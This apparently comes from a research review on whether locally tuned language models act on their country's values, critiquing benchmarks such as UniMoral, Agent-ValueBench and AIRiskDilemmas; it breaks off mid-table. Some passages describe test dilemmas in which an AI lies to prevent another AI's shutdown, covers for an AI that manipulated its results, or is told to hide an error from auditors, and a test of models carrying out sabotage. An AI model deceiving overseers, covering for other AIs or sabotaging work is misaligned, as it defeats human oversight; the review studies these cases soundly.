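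Farid and colleagues argue that translation can't explain this gap, because UniMoral involves no translation. But the dilemmas and the people who judged them differ between languages, so some sets may be harder. Guessing between two actions would score about 0.5, so the Hindi result probably includes many misunderstood questions or unusable answers. Such low scores are weak evidence that a model holds foreign values.

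The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. In the explanations from Qwen3.5 27B, the best-performing model, utilitarian reasoning was the most prominent kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties came first. A locally tuned model that replies in fluent Indonesian may therefore still weigh a conflict much as it would in English.

Sahabat-AI's small lead over Gemma 2 on the Indonesian benchmark could come from better comprehension of Indonesian. Prompt language alone can't explain it, because every model received Indonesian prompts. A tester could check the comprehension explanation by giving both models the same dilemmas in English. Comprehension would be the likelier explanation if the lead disappeared, but if it remained, the models would probably differ in what they favour. The 2026 paper *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* separates a further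 factor, the language in which the model reasons about the dilemma.

### Is there a local right answer?

The five principles of Pancasila do not settle the case of the street vendors, because humanity and social justice support both the vendors' claim to a living and the patients' claim to an ambulance. Any local answer therefore has to come from local people. In the Indonesian data, the most popular option received on average only 61.6 percent of the five votes.

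That figure, 0.616, is also the highest PMS a model could reach. Supryadi and colleagues treat it as the human baseline and describe scores of around 0.5 as "substantial misalignment". But a typical Indonesian would score much lower than 0.616. Fleiss' kappa is defined as

kappa = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is how often two respondents agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. With an average kappa of 0.187 and a Pₑ of about 0.25, P is about 0.39. One more Indonesian, scored in the same way as the models, would thus get about 0.39, roughly the score of Google's tiny Gemma 3 1B (0.386) and well below GPT-5.4's 0.515. The large models are not more Indonesian than Indonesians. They tend to choose the option that appeals to most people, whereas individuals often hold minority views.

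Five votes are also too few to identify a majority reliably. If everyone chose at random among four options, the most popular answer would get about 50 percent of the votes on average, so part of the 0.616 is noise that no model could predict. If 55 percent of Indonesians preferred one of two actions, a panel of five would favour the other about 41 percent of the time.

Comparing a model with the majority answer and comparing it with the distribution of answers can give different results, even with a perfect panel. Suppose 60 percent of people would find the vendors a new site and 40 percent would clear them. A model that always chooses the new site matches the majority, while one that chooses it in 60 percent of runs and clearance in the rest matches the distribution.

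| | Always the new site | New site in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average MVAS | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average PMS | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Difference from people's distribution | 0.40 | 0 |

The last row is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match people's. The second model does better only on this measure. Minority answers earn some credit under PMS, but a model still gets the highest score by always choosing the most popular answer. Supryadi and colleagues took a single answer from each model, but scoring a model against a distribution requires sampling many answers or reading the model's answer probabilities, as Agarwal and colleagues did with Indian opinion.

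Scoring models against the majority answer can also hide failures that matter to minorities. Farid and colleagues cite work by Russo and colleagues in which models reproduced people's moral judgments less well where people disagreed. The Sri Lankan project left some of this disagreement out of its training data, since a value that 45 percent of respondents endorsed would not have been included. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns against training models towards a single answer where people disagree, because this may suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture.

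Matching the distribution is a sensible goal for a model that simulates public opinion or explains how people see a question, but less so for an assistant that acts. If 40 percent of local people would forward the daughter's message to her father, an assistant that forwarded it in 40 percent of identical cases would be treating employees differently at random. Always taking the majority's choice is more consistent, but a large minority may find that choice unacceptable. A panel could also state which actions it would not tolerate, much as the participants in Re³Culture listed responses to avoid. If 60 percent would decline the father's request and 40 percent would forward the message, but nearly everyone could accept asking the daughter first, asking her would be a better target for the assistant than declining or forwarding.

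## Do value priorities reach the actions a model takes?

Most of the evidence so far concerns opinions and judgments, but the office assistant also has to act on the father's e-mail. Some researchers have tested whether models choose actions that match the values they state. Others have scored the values models show in their behaviour when using tools. These experiments study general-purpose models or value tuning in general, not released national models.

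### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduces ValueActionLens, a test that presents the same value, country and topic twice, first as a statement and then as a choice of action. The test combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, and pairs each of the 132 settings with 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory. For each pairing, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. For example, an action that expresses "social power" is choosing the family's health care provider and making sure everyone goes along with it.

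In the first task, a model rates how far it agrees with the value in that setting. In the second, it picks one of the two actions. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task and compared the two tasks in three ways. The *alignment rate* reduces every answer to "agree" or "disagree" and calculates an F1 score:

F1 = 2b / (2b + m),

where b is the number of cases in which the model disagreed with the value in both tasks, and m is the number of mismatches. With 700 such cases and 1,100 mismatches, F1 is 1,400/2,500, or 0.56. The *alignment distance* is the difference between the two averaged answers, which keeps the detail that the first measure discards. The *alignment ranking* lists the 56 values by that distance, so that the largest gaps come first.

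The table gives the alignment rate for six of the 12 countries, then the share of all 7,392 cases in which the two answers did not match.

| Model | US | Germany | India | Philippines | Nigeria | Uganda | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled) | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 16.3% |
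| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 14.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 19.2% |

Most of the models were less consistent in African and Asian settings than in North American and European ones. However, the F1 scores exaggerate how inconsistent the models are, because F1 ignores cases in which a model agreed with a value both times, and models agree with most values. For example, GPT-3.5's alignment rate is about a third of GPT-4o's, although its mismatch rate was only five percentage points higher.

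The direction of the gap also differs between models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. In most of its mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with a value and then chose the action against it. A developer who knows only the size of the gap can't tell whether strengthening a stated value would produce too much or too little of the matching behaviour.

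Some of the mismatches probably come from the labels. Annotators from the countries concerned judged 88 percent of a sample of the actions correct, so a fair number may not express the intended value. In one example from India, a model rejected "social power" at work and then chose to delegate tasks and hold a team to its deadlines, which many people would call ordinary management.

The results for individual values are more useful to a developer than the averages. For GPT-4o-mini in the Philippines, "choosing own goals" had the largest gap of all 56 values, while in the United States its gap was small. That value is close to the daughter's side of the office case. This model's statements about personal freedom would therefore be a poor guide to its choices in the kind of setting where a local developer might want to adjust them. But the test contains no answers from Filipinos, so it can't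 show whether the model's statements or its actions were closer to local opinion.

### Ten models with almost the same choices

People don't reliably act on their stated values either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave a values questionnaire and a set of dilemmas to a group of Americans and to ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They drew the dilemmas from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, divided equally among careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and a Qwen model wrote actions to match each of Schwartz's ten values, and every question offered four of these actions. In one, a mother learns that her former partner is taking their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house. She can insist on being consulted, propose a meeting about their agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind his father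 of the family's traditions.

This gave each model and person two lists of ten numbers, one with their ratings of the ten values on the Portrait Values Questionnaire and one with how often they chose each value's actions. Huang and colleagues compared the lists using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation between stated and enacted values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people who passed the attention checks.

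These figures do not show that models are less consistent than people. With only ten values in each list, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8, and the interval for 0.41 is similar. A gap between stated values and choices is evidently common and not peculiar to machines. A developer would still need to know if a tuned model had one, because customers who read the model's survey results will expect its actions to match.

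The models' choices were also nearly identical. In the dilemmas, every pair had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00, whether the companies were American or Chinese. On the questionnaire, most pairs were above 0.85. If the base models available to a developer share the same defaults, switching from Llama to Qwen won't bring the model closer to local priorities, and local tuning will have to change those defaults. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), which used eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology, also reports that a model's country of origin did not reliably predict its cultural pattern. American models often showed the "holistic" style of thinking that psychologists associate with East Asia.

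The 0.99 correlations between models are weaker evidence of shared defaults than they seem. They compare totals over thousands of questions, so two models could disagree on many individual dilemmas and still choose each value equally often. The average of the 47 Americans also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models, so the common pattern may come partly from the questions. For example, proposing a meeting is probably better advice than reminding a former partner of family traditions, whatever one's values are. The researchers did not ask people outside the United States, so their results can't show whether the models' common pattern is an obstacle elsewhere.

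Individual people varied far more than the models did, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this variation is noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues then named a value and asked four of the models to pick the action that best reflected it. The models were right 88.7 percent of the time, so recognising which action fits a value is separate from choosing that action unprompted. The models did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held the value strongly. Gemini had the largest drop, 3.9 points on average.

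### Scoring a whole sequence of actions

In both of these tests, an "action" is a sentence that the model selects. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has models carry out tasks instead. It contains 394 simulated environments across 16 fields. Each environment is a small program that holds records and gives the model tools to search, add, change or delete them. Each of the 4,335 tasks involves a conflict between two values, which are not named, and the conflict emerges only as the model works. The values come from 28 psychological inventories, including Schwartz's. Psychologists checked and repaired every task.

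Each task has two example solutions, one for each value, and a scoring guide based on them. The guide covers what the model pays attention to, how it interprets what it finds, and what it does. A separate language model reads the record of the whole run and gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points. The score for one value is

adherence = R × Σ(w × y) / (2 × Σw),

where y is an item's points, w is its weight and R sets the scale, which appears to run from 0 to 10.

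An invented guide for the father's e-mail might have three items for family duty: searching for the daughter's plans (weight 1), treating the father's worry as a good reason (weight 1) and telling him what the message says (weight 2). An assistant that did the first two fully but then asked the daughter instead of telling him would earn 2, 2 and 0 points. Its adherence would be 10 × 4/8, or 5. The assistant gets credit for attention and interpretation even when they don't decide the outcome. This helps detect a weak priority, but an office would want a separate score for the final action.

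Whichever value scores higher on a task wins that comparison, and a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired contests, turns the wins into a ranking. It gives each value a strength θ so that

probability that v beats u = θ_v / (θ_v + θ_u).

Dong and colleagues compared what four models say with what they do by giving them the same items, from two of the inventories, as multiple-choice questions and as tasks. They describe the resulting value tendencies as "strikingly divergent". Some divergence is likely from the scoring alone, since a multiple-choice answer picks one option while a task response can earn points for both values under the guide. They also prove that the two formats always give the same profile if and only if they turn a model's tendencies into behaviour in the same way, but whether they do has to be tested experimentally.

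On an inventory of everyday life values, 14 recent models, all running on the same simple software, had the highest average adherence to family loyalty (7.54), which ranked first or second in ten of them. Independence averaged 4.34. Privacy had the lowest average, 3.59, and ranked among the bottom three in every model. Taken at face value, these results mean the models would put the father first in the office case.

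On Schwartz's inventory, however, self-direction was among the three strongest values (6.80), and conformity was usually near the bottom. Self-direction is similar to independence, so the same models seem to favour personal freedom in one set of tasks and family in the other. Privacy in an inventory of everyday life can also mean time alone rather than keeping letters confidential. Neither ranking shows what a base model would do by default in the father's case, so that would have to be measured on similar tasks.

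Dong and colleagues emphasise how similar the models are, and the models' average scores do fall within narrow bands, but their scores on individual values differ more. The highest- and lowest-scoring models differed by at least 1.6 points on each of the 14 everyday values, and by 4.5 on scientific understanding. Family loyalty ranked only eighth for Llama 3.3 70B. A developer could therefore benefit from checking several base models on the values that matter locally.

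Scoring values from a record of actions is also difficult. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge records of agents at work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.72 when they classified concrete habits, such as when an agent asks questions, but only 0.38 when they rated Schwartz's values. The task-specific guides in Agent-ValueBench should help, because they tie each score to an observable act.

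### The software and instructions around the model

An agent needs a *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and returns the results of its actions. Dong and colleagues moved three models from their simple harness to Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Under OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second in Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of Schwartz's values, and its adherence score rose by 2.62 points, compared with 1.12 in GPT-5.4 and 0.58 in Kimi K2.5. Conformity was also the value that failed to carry over in Nie and colleagues' Reddit tests.

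The same harness could have opposite effects on two models. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 and raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. A developer therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and subtract it from the results of others.

Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family. They found that 74 percent of harness effects on single values exceeded one point, and they compare these effects with differences of 0.33 to 1.25 points between models' overall averages. Averages vary less than single values do, so this comparison exaggerates the harness's importance. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because the study's more than 60,000 runs amount to roughly one per model and task. Still, a test of local tuning should run every model in the same harness, preferably the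 one the office will use.

Instructions can also change the ranking. Dong and colleagues chose a target order for five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) that was very different from each model's own. When they put this order in the prompt, an average of 1.3 values ended up in the right place, barely more than the 1 expected from a random order. When they supplied it as a *skill*, a set of instructions built into the harness, the average was 3.7. GPT-5.4 in Codex reproduced the whole order.

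The comparison is biased towards skills, because the researchers took each model's best skill result from several harnesses but tried the prompt in only one. The instructions also named the five values that the tasks measured. Nobody has shown that a skill describing, say, Vietnamese priorities would make a model choose as Vietnamese people would. Such a skill would be a cheaper alternative to local tuning, though, so developers should include one in any comparison.

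A task's cultural setting can also affect what a model does. *CuBEs* (2026) compared models' behaviour in scenarios with and without a cultural setting. When told to carry out a long act of sabotage, the Chinese model Kimi K2 averaged 4.67 for that behaviour without a cultural setting and 8.31 across 12 cultures. For nine model-behaviour pairs, the neutral test and at least one cultural version gave opposite results. Most of these averages rest on only nine runs, and sabotage is not a choice between two decent values. But a base model's default behaviour may differ between a culturally neutral office and a Vietnamese one, so the cultural setting should also be the same for every model in a test.

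### Agents trained on one economic game

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested carry-over more directly by training GPT-4o on one game and observing its decisions in other settings. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that choice before making their own. Each player earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S, where T > R > P > S.

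The researchers trained two copies on 400 examples each. The target answers worked through the payoffs and ended with the strategy that maximises

u = (1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if the other player used the same strategy.

κ is 0 for the self-interested copy and 0.5 for the moral copy, which gives half the weight to Kant's idea of acting only on a rule one could want everyone to follow. Suppose R is 81, T is 90, S is 34 and P is 38. A self-interested second player answers cooperation with defection, since it gets 90 instead of 81. If both players did this when moving second and cooperated when moving first, each would average 62 over the two roles instead of 81. For the moral player, this loss outweighs the gain from defecting, so it cooperates.

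The two copies received the same format and amount of training, so each can serve as a rough control for the other. The table compares them with untuned GPT-4o, first in the training game and then outside it.

| Decision | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: answers cooperation with cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: returns part of an investment | 95% | 55% | 88% |
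| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal offer | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| Would buy a car that saves most lives, family aboard (0–100) | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| The same, co-worker aboard (0–100) | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Price, prompt stressing long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Price, prompt stressing competition | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

In the trust game, one player can invest money, which grows, and the other then returns part of it or keeps it all. The two copies differed by 33 percentage points in this game and 89 in the training game, a carry-over ratio of about 0.37. The difference was in the expected direction, although a purely self-interested player would never return anything.

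In the ultimatum game, however, tuning made both copies follow their formulas less closely. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get only 10 points. Even the worst offer was worth 15 points, so both formulas imply accepting every time. The untuned model nearly always accepted, but the two tuned copies accepted only about half the offers.

The next test used dilemmas about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. All three models answered that saving the pedestrians was moral in every case, but the self-interested copy differed from the other two in its willingness to buy a car that would do so. Its rating fell to 20 with a family member aboard, which Lu and colleagues interpret as self-interest. But a self-interested buyer would then want a car that protects its passengers, and the copy rated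 its willingness to buy that car at zero. The moral copy's answers were about the same as the untuned model's.

The pricing test comes closest to an agentic task. Two copies of a model sold competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy saw past prices and profits, updated its notes on plans and insights, and set a price. In a single round, ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. Untuned GPT-4o charged the most under both prompts, and the moral version charged the least.

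Under Lu and colleagues' formula for the Kantian preference, a moral seller should charge more than a self-interested one, because the formula counts what a seller would earn if both sellers charged the same price and leaves out the customers. The moral copy's low prices therefore conflict with the formula, although Lu and colleagues describe them as consistent with the preference. For a single round with κ at 0.5, the formula gives a price of about 1.71, but the moral copy charged 1.44 under the competitive prompt. Training may have strengthened a more general idea of decent behaviour that GPT-4o already had, including fairness to buyers. The exact order of the prices is also uncertain because each condition had only three runs.

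Switching between the two prompts changed prices more than tuning did, by 0.20 to 0.31 compared with 0.05 to 0.20.

Lu and colleagues report that the tuning also improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), reduced social bias and made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, with little change in factual accuracy. Economic preferences don't obviously explain these results, but practice in careful reasoning might. A matched control trained on neutral reasoning problems would help to test that explanation.

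The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of tuning can affect decisions far from its training data. The direction of the effect is harder to predict, even when a formula defines the preference exactly. A country's priorities have no such formula, so a developer who tuned an assistant on survey answers would be even less able to predict its actions without a test. A tuned rating also changed scores unevenly in the MACHIAVELLI games.

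### Working habits that survive fine-tuning

AGENTHABIT gives some evidence for fallback in agentic work, though it concerns habits rather than values. Song and colleagues classified how agents handle everyday requests on 23 scales, such as whether they ask the user questions, state their assumptions or explain that two requirements conflict. The team then trained Gemma 4 12B on records of Claude Opus 5 at work and tested it on other tasks. They scored the similarity between two models' habits from 0 to 1.

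Gemma's similarity to Claude was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.607 after DPO. The tuned models' similarity to the original Gemma was 0.908 and 0.932. Part of their small difference from the original may be ordinary variation between runs, and the rest did not bring them closer to Claude. This was one fairly small model, and a larger one or more training data might give a different result.

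In the father's case, whether the assistant asks the daughter first may depend less on how it ranks family and freedom than on whether it tends to ask questions at all. Prompts didn't easily change such habits. When the researchers told Gemma to adopt its rarest behaviour on each scale, those behaviours' average frequency rose from 3.3 to 21.5 percent, but the one requested for handling missing information stayed at 1.6 percent.

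The models' descriptions of their own behaviour were also unreliable. When Song and colleagues asked 14 models how they typically behave, the answers matched the models' most common behaviour on 51 percent of the scales, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Asking a tuned assistant what it would do therefore can't replace an agentic test.

### No direct test of a locally tuned agent

A limited search in October 2026 found no experiment that compares a locally tuned model with its base model on agentic tasks scored for values. The Thai and British projects tested their models' skill with tools, and the newer international benchmarks do the same for other languages. *WorldBench* (2026) has 1,600 tasks in seven languages and eight cultures, and its software checks whether the agent left the files and records in the right state. *J-tau* (2026) tests agents that serve customers in Japanese.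 A model could do well on either benchmark and still return to its base model's defaults when two values conflict, because it may know a local norm without relying on it. *The Culture Within* (2026) also raises this possibility.

These benchmarks would be a practical starting point for the missing experiment. A tester could use WorldBench's final-state check to record whether the daughter's message reached her father, without needing a judge to infer values from the assistant's reasoning. The tester would add value conflicts to the tasks and make the same four-way comparison as for survey questions and dilemmas.

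The test would also need to specify the language of the tools. Many offices use software with English commands, and *J-tau* found that keeping the tools in English did not substantially reduce the performance of sufficiently capable models. But it measured task success, so English tools could still make a locally tuned model choose more like its base model. Running the same conflicts with local-language and English tools would test for that.

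## What happens in dilemmas about AI itself or between two countries?

A test built around the father's e-mail would involve people from one country and a conflict that that country's values survey at least touches on. Local tuning probably helps less when the dilemma is about the AI system's own conduct, such as whether it should accept correction, keep a secret or act without permission. It also helps less when people from two countries are involved, because a survey of one country can't be used to decide whose norm applies. The evidence on both kinds of dilemma comes from general-purpose models and from value training in general, with only a little from models built in particular countries. None of it compares a released national model with its base model.

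### Dilemmas about the AI system's own conduct

Suppose the office assistant discovers that it has been miscalculating overtime pay for months, and a manager tells it to leave the error out of its report to the auditors. People in the country may have firm views on this, but survey researchers have hardly asked about them. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in many countries how much they had heard or read about AI. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on what people think about AI exist yet. Gallup's 2026 World Poll covers awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries, but these topics are far from the question of what an assistant should tell an auditor.

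The base model's developer may have trained it directly to handle dilemmas about AI or between two countries. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish principles for their models' behaviour, and an instruction-trained open model may have had similar training. The tuned model would then probably keep the base model's defaults, because they would be strong and the local data would barely change the odds of either option.

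This prediction is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. The WVS includes a question about respect for authority, so a model tuned on a country that values authority might become more willing to obey the manager or to defer to the auditors. A raw pretrained model has had no such assistant training, so its defaults may be weaker, and the local developer's instruction data would matter more.

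Researchers could test the prediction on AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). To build it, Chiu, Wang and colleagues started from 1,040 simple two-option questions, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each question into ten detailed dilemmas, then sampled 3,000 of them. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has manipulated its test results while developing treatments for incurable diseases. Shutting that AI down would halt trials that are helping dying patients.

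Claude also identified the values behind each of the two actions and sorted them into 16 classes, such as truthfulness, care and privacy, which the researchers had drawn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's principles. When a model picks an action, the values behind it count as winning against the values behind the other action. The researchers converted these wins into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and work much like the Bradley–Terry ranking in Agent-ValueBench. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of contests. Because one action can express several values, a value may gain points by often appearing beside a more important one.

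Privacy ranked first or second in all the flagship models, while creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. In Agent-ValueBench, privacy ranked near the bottom, so a ranking from one setting may not hold in another.

Care ranked among the top three values for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but only tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, which resembles the father's case, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique reads a student's essay that contains a coded cry for help about problems at home. Gemini and DeepSeek reported it to human overseers, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not. Two developers who applied the same local tuning to different base models could therefore start from opposite defaults.

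Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. The stated rankings correlated slightly negatively with the rankings from the dilemmas (−0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude). Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, although it came first in their dilemma choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how much such gaps depend on how researchers ask the questions.

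### Do the rankings predict other behaviour?

Within the dilemmas, the researchers calculated how much more often an action was risky when it expressed a given value:

relative risk = P(risky action | value present) / P(risky action | value absent).

The figure was 0.22 for truthfulness and power seeking, and 1.98 for care and privacy violations. But Claude wrote the dilemmas and labelled both the values and the risks, so these figures may partly reflect how Claude writes about care.

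HarmBench, a separate test of whether models assist with harms such as cybercrime and bioweapons, provides a more independent comparison. Across 28 models, safer behaviour correlated moderately with higher ratings for privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40), and with lower ratings for sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48). If the researchers tested all 16 values, about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and only the sustainability result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Many of the models are also closely related, such as three sizes of GPT-4.1. The rankings may reflect how thoroughly a company trained its models for safety, without the values themselves causing the behaviour.

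The study compares models across companies, sizes and amounts of reasoning, but it does not compare a locally tuned model with its base. Rankings were mostly similar across sizes in the same family, except in Gemma 3, so someone testing a regional model built on Gemma 3 27B could not use a smaller Gemma 3 as the comparison. The dilemmas are only in English, and Chiu and colleagues warn that the values in them may lean towards Western ideas. Human annotators checked the value labels but did not choose actions, so the data set gives testers no local target for a model's choices.

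*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on fallback in these dilemmas, though its models were trained on a written set of principles, not on a country's values. The researchers pretrained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For some models, they added short first-person comments, based on the principles, to about a tenth of the documents. One model's data included these comments throughout pretraining, another's included the same comments only at the end, and a plain model's included none. All of the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, whose answers also expressed the principles.

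On AIRiskDilemmas, the model trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the plain model and the model trained on the comments late both favoured learning and creativity. The researchers consider the first ranking closer to the principles. The model trained on the comments from the start also chose the risky action less often than the one trained on them late, by 19 percentage points. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text, the gap was only about 4 points.

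National developers add their data late, so this result supports the fallback prediction. Even 300,000 conversations did not give the plain model the early model's priorities. The late comments made models more resistant to jailbreaks, so late training can change some behaviour without reordering values in unfamiliar dilemmas. But these models are very small by current standards, and larger ones might respond differently. The researchers also inferred the models' preferences from token probabilities.

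### Ten cultural answers to the same question

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) tested which culture's advice models prefer. OpenAI's o3 model wrote ten answers to each of 2,182 open questions about family, work, education and other parts of life. Each answer represented one of the ten cultural clusters in GLOBE, a study of leadership and culture in 62 societies. The researchers then had 17 popular models choose among the answers, which didn't name their clusters. They varied the order so that each cluster appeared equally often in every position.

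Every model chose the Nordic answer most often. They chose it 20.2 percent of the time on average, about twice the rate expected by chance, with a range from 16.1 percent for Cohere's Command R to 30.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Germanic Europe followed with 12.4 percent and sub-Saharan Africa with 11.5 percent. The Middle East and North Africa received 5.8 percent and Eastern Europe 5.6 percent. On family questions, the Nordic share rose to 23.9 percent.

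Models generally made choices similar to those of other models from the same company, but not the same country. Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese, yet Qwen was grouped with models from Google and OpenAI, and DeepSeek with models from Anthropic and Meta. The study did not compare a locally tuned model with its base model, so it shows which defaults models share but not whether tuning can change them.

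The Nordic preference may also come partly from how o3 wrote the answers. If o3 tended to write the Nordic answer as a fair compromise, models would favour it for the same reason they proposed collaborative solutions to the Indonesian dilemmas. Five reviewers checked that each answer was reasonable for its cluster, but Rahman and Salam did not compare the models' choices with those of people from the ten clusters. The questions were also all in English.

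CCD-Bench also leaves open whose norm should apply. It offers ten answers to each question, but nobody in the question has to deal with someone who would answer differently. A tester could still use it to check whether a locally tuned model chooses answers from its country's own cluster more often than a matched control does, provided local people have confirmed that they prefer those answers.

### Advice to governments

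*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests models on dilemmas between two countries. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In a typical one, a country considers whether to move troops into a disputed border area or accept an old treaty. The researchers put different countries into the roles, which produced 66,473 questions, and asked seven models what the country should do.

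The models differed significantly only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recommended force more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The advice also depended on which country received it. When the choice was between force and no force, Qwen2, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half of the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India.

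The company's home country doesn't explain these differences well. When given three options, Llama 3.1 8B chose force about 26 percentage points more often than Meta's 70-billion-parameter version. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the American think tank behind the benchmark, later added China's DeepSeek-V3. In CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, DeepSeek-V3's results are close to those of two American models, Gemini and Llama 3.1 8B, although the text describes its readiness to escalate as a tendency shared with other Chinese models. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* attributes the differences to training data and fine-tuning, but the benchmark cannot separate the effects of the two.

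Neither the original study nor the eight-model version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), includes a locally tuned model alongside its base. The researchers also did not ask diplomats or citizens what they would do, so there is no correct answer to compare the models' answers with. Swapping the countries' roles is still a useful method. If an Indonesian model gave Indonesia and Malaysia different advice in the same position, it would have learned to favour a country and not just a value.

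Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used such swaps to find where this favouritism comes from. They compared seven raw pretrained models with the assistants their developers made from them. The models read about disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. In English, raw Qwen 2.5 was about neutral towards China, with log-odds of −0.15, equivalent to choosing China roughly 46 percent of the time. The assistant scored 2.91, or about 95 percent. The assistant's preference for China was much weaker against Indonesia (0.78, or 69 percent) than against Japan (4.39, or 99 percent).

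Six of the seven assistants had shifted in the direction expected from their company's home country or region, although with so few models this could be due to chance. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that raw models may have preferences that a forced choice does not reveal. For Qwen, at least, the contrast suggests that an Indonesian developer who starts from the raw model would inherit much less of this preference than one who starts from the assistant. Instruction data generated by another Qwen assistant, as in the Thai project, might reintroduce the preference.

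Late training had a very large effect here. This need not conflict with the result of Minder and colleagues, because favouring a named country is much simpler to learn than weighing values in a new dilemma. Models from local developers can evidently favour their own country too. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model consistently took Korea's side in four East Asian disputes, even when the questions were not in Korean, while a Japanese model showed no clear bias. The analysis compares the models with national positions, not with their base models. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, found that the language of the question mattered about as much as the developer's origin, and that all 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin.

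### A gift from a foreign supplier

Suppose an Indonesian firm uses a locally tuned purchasing agent, a model that compares offers and places orders. A foreign supplier wants to give the firm a holiday hamper, a customary gift among the firm's partners. The supplier's country forbids its companies to give such gifts. The agent can accept the hamper and record it, decline it, or ask a manager.

Suppose also that most people on an Indonesian panel would accept the gift, because refusing would embarrass the sender and the foreign rule binds only the supplier. Suppose too that the base model declines suppliers' gifts by default. Both assumptions are invented, and a real panel might well decline. The table shows what each explanation of the agent's behaviour predicts for this case and two variants.

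| Who forbids the gift? | Carry-over | Fallback | Plain legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supplier's country | Accept | Decline | Decline |
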